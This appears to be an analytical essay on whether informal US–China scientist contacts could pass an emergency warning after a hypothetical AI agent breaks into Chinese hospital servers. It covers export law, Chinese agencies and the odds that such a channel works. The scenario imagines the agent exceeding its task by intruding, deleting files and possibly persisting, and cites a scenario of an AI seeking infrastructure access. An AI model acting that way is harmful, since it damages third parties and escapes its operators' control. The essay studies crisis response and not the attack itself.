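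Under an exemption for emergencies, the US cyber export control does not cover know-how about intrusion software that people share for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", according to the *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) notes that this holds whether or not the recipient is a government body. The exemption does not extend to software used to direct an attack.

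However, the definition of incident response may exclude Wen. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) quotes it as exchanging necessary information with those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". The hospital's computer department fits that description, and hospitals get easier terms under the regulation anyway. Wen, as a professor, probably doesn't fit it. Dana's company could therefore lawfully tell the most to the hospital's computer staff, whom she has never met.

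The lawyers could avoid this problem in two ways. Dana could leave out the technical know-how and send only the time of the attack and a request to disconnect some machines, which would not teach anyone how to break into a computer. Or the company could publish the details and Dana could send Wen a link, because BIS confirms that the controls do not apply to published information. But publication would also inform criminals, and the company might hesitate for hours before announcing its own accident publicly.

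Wen's employer, the Beijing Academy of AI, is also subject to US export restrictions. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a list of organisations that the department considers a threat to US interests, and accused it of developing large AI models for defence purposes. Under BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), Americans need a licence to send the academy anything that the export regulations cover, and officials refuse applications by default. The emergency exemption would not remove this requirement, because information exempt from the cyber control usually remains under the general regulations. The academy, which had hosted the IDAIS meeting on red lines a year earlier, condemned the listing and said it had actively engaged in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

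A recent export-control order would probably make the lawyers even more cautious. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never sees its weights or code. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

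That order would not stop Dana from calling Wen today. But it came without notice, and another could come during an accident. A new order would most affect Chinese citizens who work at American companies without permanent US residency. They are among the employees most likely to have friends in Chinese laboratories, and they might need a licence even to look at the model that had failed.

### What Dana could safely say

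Guest and Williams distinguish two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's systems already are. If Dana explained the training method that made the agent so good at finding flaws, that would be proliferation. If she said that it had broken into 300 servers in 20 minutes, Wen would learn what American agents can do, but not how to build one.

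Disclosure is harder to avoid, because even the choice of subject can reveal something. Guest and Williams point out that if participants talk mainly about AI cyberattacks, listeners from the other country may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the speakers' country has models that have become better at carrying them out. News that a developer has suddenly tightened its safety measures can have the same effect. Dana cannot warn Wen about an agent that breaks into servers without revealing that her company has one. But the Chinese administrators can see the damage on their own machines, so her call reveals less than a call about an accident inside an American laboratory would.

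A careful message might read as follows:

> One of our software agents has been damaging servers in China since about 16:00 UTC. We did not intend this. The agent connected from the four addresses below and left behind the program named below. Please have someone disconnect the affected machines and remove the program. We have cut off the agent's access to our model. Whoever is handling this can reach our security team through the number on our public website.

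From this, administrators know what to look for and can check their own records. They can call the public telephone number to confirm that the warning came from the company. The message leaves out the model's design, its test results and the flaw through which the agent got in. Without knowing the flaw, administrators could clean a server but leave it open to the same attack. The company would have to report the flaw to the maker of the software, who could then repair it for everyone.

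### Reaching Wen and convincing him

At 11 a.m. in San Francisco it is 3 a.m. in Beijing, and Wen's phone is probably on silent. China blocks Signal and WhatsApp, so Dana would most likely write to him on WeChat, which the Chinese authorities can monitor. The monitoring might help, since the former US official in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that Chinese intelligence reports travel fast. But it would be an unreliable channel, because a censor would have to notice the message and understand it.

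The friendship depends on meeting in person, which both governments can make harder. American visas are one obstacle, and in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. If Dana had not seen Wen for two years, he might have changed his number or moved to a job where he could no longer talk to her.

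When Wen wakes up and reads the message, he has to decide whether it is safe to answer. IAPS notes that Chinese participants' ties to the state may limit what they can say, and Wen's ties may limit him. China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers data related to national security and interests, a category vague enough to make a scholar nervous about discussing a hospital's network with an American company. A cautious professor would report the message to the university first and reply later. That would be fine for Dana, who most needs him to report it.

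Wen would probably not find the story absurd, because a specialist like Wen would know the argument. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major AI risk they tracked except privacy. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a Chinese standards body telling AI providers to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection does not show how common such views are.

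Wen would find it harder to judge whether this was an accident. He knows Dana and may be sure that she is honest. She knows what task the engineers gave the agent, but she cannot rule out that a colleague, an intruder or an intelligence agency redirected it. The players in the Green-Land exercise decided that nobody would believe a claim of accident in a tense moment, and a friend's word would make such a claim only a little more believable.

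Then Wen has to repeat the message in Chinese to people who don't know Dana. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that where Americans say "system", the Chinese may say "platform". If "agent" became "hacking program" before the message reached a ministry, the accident would sound like an attack.

### Whom Wen could tell

Wen needs someone in the Chinese state to clean the servers and someone senior to hear the explanation before China blames Washington. These are probably different people in different offices.

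*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which Sheehan wrote after the May 2026 summit, maps the Chinese bodies that deal with AI. Sheehan warns that outsiders can only partly understand these bodies' internal politics, and wrote the map for diplomats planning a dialogue, not for a professor trying to pass on a warning in an emergency. In the table below, the roles come from the map, while the routes for reaching each body are guesses based on the posts and contacts of scientists in the unofficial dialogues.

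| Body | Its use in this case | A scientist's possible way in | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC and its cybersecurity coordinator, CNCERT | Warn the operators of the servers; tell senior leaders | Experts who help write AI safety standards | Little experience with foreign officials |
| Industry ministry | Supply engineers and testing | The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose staff have attended IDAIS | Mainly supports the CAC on AI rules |
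| National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning) | Coordinate other ministries | The China AI Safety and Development Association | Its coordinating role on AI is not public |
| Science ministry | Explain to leaders what the failure means | Scientists who advise it | Little direct part in regulation |
| Foreign Ministry | Answer Washington | Fu Ying or colleagues at Tsinghua CISS | Cannot repair a server |
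| Ministry of State Security | Examine the flaw | It might contact Wen first | It is a foreign intelligence service and might want to exploit the flaw |

Throughout the map, Sheehan finds that the people best placed to deal with Americans often lack power, while powerful people often have no experience of dealing with foreigners or don't want to. For example, it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members, though Sheehan heard that it is under the planning commission, which has ties to He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks.

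CNCERT is Wen's best choice for the servers, even if he knows nobody there. Its staff could pass on four addresses and the name of a program without understanding how the model works. They may already have a report from the hospital, and Dana's message would explain what they were seeing. The message might also make them ask why an American company had told a professor before telling them.

A well-known contact would help more with the explanation. The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue Lan as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. If Wen has met Xue through IDAIS, the news could reach a senior official in two calls. But the official would hear a claim about American intentions third-hand.

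### A reply that Dana can trust

Dana's company needs to know whether the programs have stopped running, and the US government needs to know whether Beijing thinks it is under attack. Wen might reply after six hours, "They have dealt with it." He may be repeating what a CNCERT engineer told him, or what a ministry asked him to say. After the Singapore meeting in April, American officials could not be sure whom a Chinese expert had been speaking for, and Dana would have no better way to tell whom Wen was speaking for.

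Chinese law also limits what Wen can tell Dana. Rules from 2021 bar people who find a software flaw that is not yet public from sharing it with anyone abroad except the software's maker. If Chinese engineers discovered how the agent had got in, Dana's company might have to wait to hear it from the maker. Until then, the company could not rule out that other copies of the agent were using the same flaw elsewhere.

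She should also ask whether she is really talking to Wen. Software can imitate a voice or a writing style, and an agent that has broken into hospital servers might have broken into his account as well. Two people who have met can easily guard against this by agreeing in advance on a question that only the other could answer.

### How the chances multiply

Suppose that each of the five links has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. This figure is invented, and it may be too high for permission to speak. The chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the route would fail about two times out of three even though each step is fairly reliable. If the company's lawyers were half as likely to agree, the total would also halve, to about 16%.

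A second contact would improve the odds of a warning getting through. If a colleague of Dana's could reach another Chinese scientist by a completely separate route, the chance that both routes fail would be 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%, leaving a 55% chance that at least one succeeds.

But the routes would not be completely separate. The same lawyers would decide whether either engineer could call, and both Chinese scientists might turn to the same office in Beijing. If each link works 80% of the time, both shared links work 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Each route's other three links all work 51% of the time, so at least one route gets through them 76% of the time. The warning would therefore have about a 49% chance of getting through (0.64 × 0.76).

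| Arrangement | Chance of a trusted reply |
|---|---|
| One contact | 33% |
| Two contacts with separate routes | 55% |
| Two contacts with two links in common | 49% |
| Three contacts with two links in common | 57% |
| Ten contacts with two links in common | 64% |
| Two contacts, with the two common links raised to 95% | 69% |

If ten contacts had entirely separate routes, the chance of the warning getting through would be 98%. When all the routes share two links, the chance can't exceed 64%, however many scientists Dana's colleagues know, because the warning fails if the lawyers refuse or the office in Beijing doesn't answer. With two contacts, making the shared links more reliable would help more than adding eight contacts. Real routes probably overlap more than in this example, since many of the same people attend several dialogues.

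The calculation also treats any reply that Dana trusts as a success, even if the reply is wrong.

### The case for using these ties, and its limits

Supporters can fairly say that once Dana had permission, she could make her call in a minute, while an official message needs wording that several agencies accept. Her advantage disappears if the lawyers take four hours or Wen is asleep, and in some emergencies neither route would be fast enough. In a scenario published by Lawfare, an AI system accumulates money on the world's stock markets and tries to get into critical infrastructure, leaving the two countries perhaps minutes to act together, which is too little time to pass a message through a professor and a ministry.

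Wen would understand the message better than most diplomats and know what to ask. He might ask, for example, whether the agent could still receive instructions. But he has not seen the hospital's records, and Dana may not be allowed to show him the company's. His expertise would be much more useful if the people handling the accident invited him to look at the machines.

Trust and deniability are the other two advantages. Wen has reason to take Dana seriously at once, and Beijing could clean the servers without admitting it had taken advice from an American. This matters if China's leaders are refusing official calls out of anger. But neither government has to stand by anything Dana or Wen said, so someone who wanted to treat the accident as an attack could ignore them.

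### The case against, and how far it holds

Dana could give a first warning even though she speaks only for herself or, at best, her company. Critics would object first to her lack of authority, but this matters less than it seems for a first warning because the recipients can check it themselves, as a fire brigade can when a passer-by reports a fire.

Intelligence collection is a more practical worry. Chinese intelligence officers would read her message and might ask Wen to keep her talking, and their American counterparts might take an interest in her afterwards. IAPS warns that contact with people from a rival country can damage careers, and that officials may see it as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. The best defence is to write every message as though both governments will read it, and to give one's own government a copy. That protects secrets but doesn't fully protect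 Wen, who could still face questions about why an American had his number.

Contradictory messages could do more harm. If Dana told Wen the incident was an accident while the State Department told Beijing it was still investigating, Chinese officials might conclude that one of them was lying. It would be worse if three engineers called three professors and each reported a different number of damaged servers. The company can reduce this danger by allowing only one timestamped statement, which names the US agency that has the same information, but it cannot stop US officials from changing their account an hour later.

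False reassurance is the most serious objection, because it applies even when the call gets through. Dana might sincerely report that the agent had stopped, Wen might pass this on, and CNCERT might turn to other work while a copy the engineers had missed went on deleting files. This mistake is more likely between friends, since people check less when they trust the source. Dana should therefore report what the engineers have done and seen, such as "we cut off its access at 18:40", and leave the Chinese side to find out whether the damage has stopped.

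### Four jobs, four answers

Of the jobs an emergency channel has to do, unofficial ties look most useful for alerting. An alert can work even if no answer comes back, so it needs only the first four of the five links. If each link has an 80% chance of working, the chance of success is 41% with four links, compared with 33% with all five. The recipient can check the warning against the servers, and a repeated warning does little harm. The company should still send it through official routes at the same time.

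Scientists could also do much of the explaining, but probably later than supporters hope. In the first hours, Dana's lawyers would keep her from saying much, and Wen would have few facts. After a day or two, once both governments knew about the accident and had approved a conversation, the two could exchange information better than most officials could.

Unofficial contacts would be poor at vouching for a warning. Dana can vouch for what she saw and Wen can vouch for Dana, but neither knows what the American intelligence agencies were doing that morning. If Beijing suspected an attack, it would need records its own experts could examine, or an assurance from someone who would face consequences for lying.

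Participants in unofficial dialogues should not negotiate. They cannot promise that one country will hold back if the other does, and a private offer might confuse official talks. The Logan Act of 1799 also forbids private Americans to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, although no court has ever convicted anyone under it.

### Cheap preparations

Most of the delay in this story comes from decisions that people could have made months earlier. Dana's company could ask its lawyers now to approve a template for the warning, with spaces for the time, the addresses and the name of the program. It could also ask the Commerce Department whether sending the completed form to a named Chinese university would need a licence. The Americans who consulted the Pentagon about their 2024 talks in Thailand set a modest precedent. A standing approval for one narrow form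 would be more than Pentagon officials gave them, but much less than permission to discuss AI accidents freely.

Wen would need something similar from his university or a ministry, such as written permission to receive the form, pass it to CNCERT and confirm that it arrived. This would protect him from suspicion of dealing secretly with foreigners. It would also make him look more like an agent of the state, but that hardly matters here because Dana wants her warning to reach the state.

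Each dialogue could also keep a short private list of people who have agreed to take urgent messages, with a substitute for each and a way to reach them at night. The organisers should choose people from different institutions, including some who would turn to different Chinese agencies. Otherwise a longer list would add little. The list should also include government contact points, so that a scientist who gets a warning at 3 a.m. can forward it without working out which ministry is responsible.

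The list would need testing. Elmgren and Koh want officials to keep an incident channel working through routine exchanges, and scientists could keep theirs working with a joint exercise twice a year. The organisers would invent an accident, send the form without notice and record how long each link took. They could use published research to avoid revealing anything sensitive. Guest and Williams list methods for detecting dangerous AI behaviour among the safer technical subjects to discuss.

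An exercise would take each participant an afternoon and would replace the invented 80% with measurements. If seven out of ten messages reached a Chinese scientist within an hour but only two reached CNCERT, the organisers would know that they needed a contact at CNCERT more than they needed another professor.
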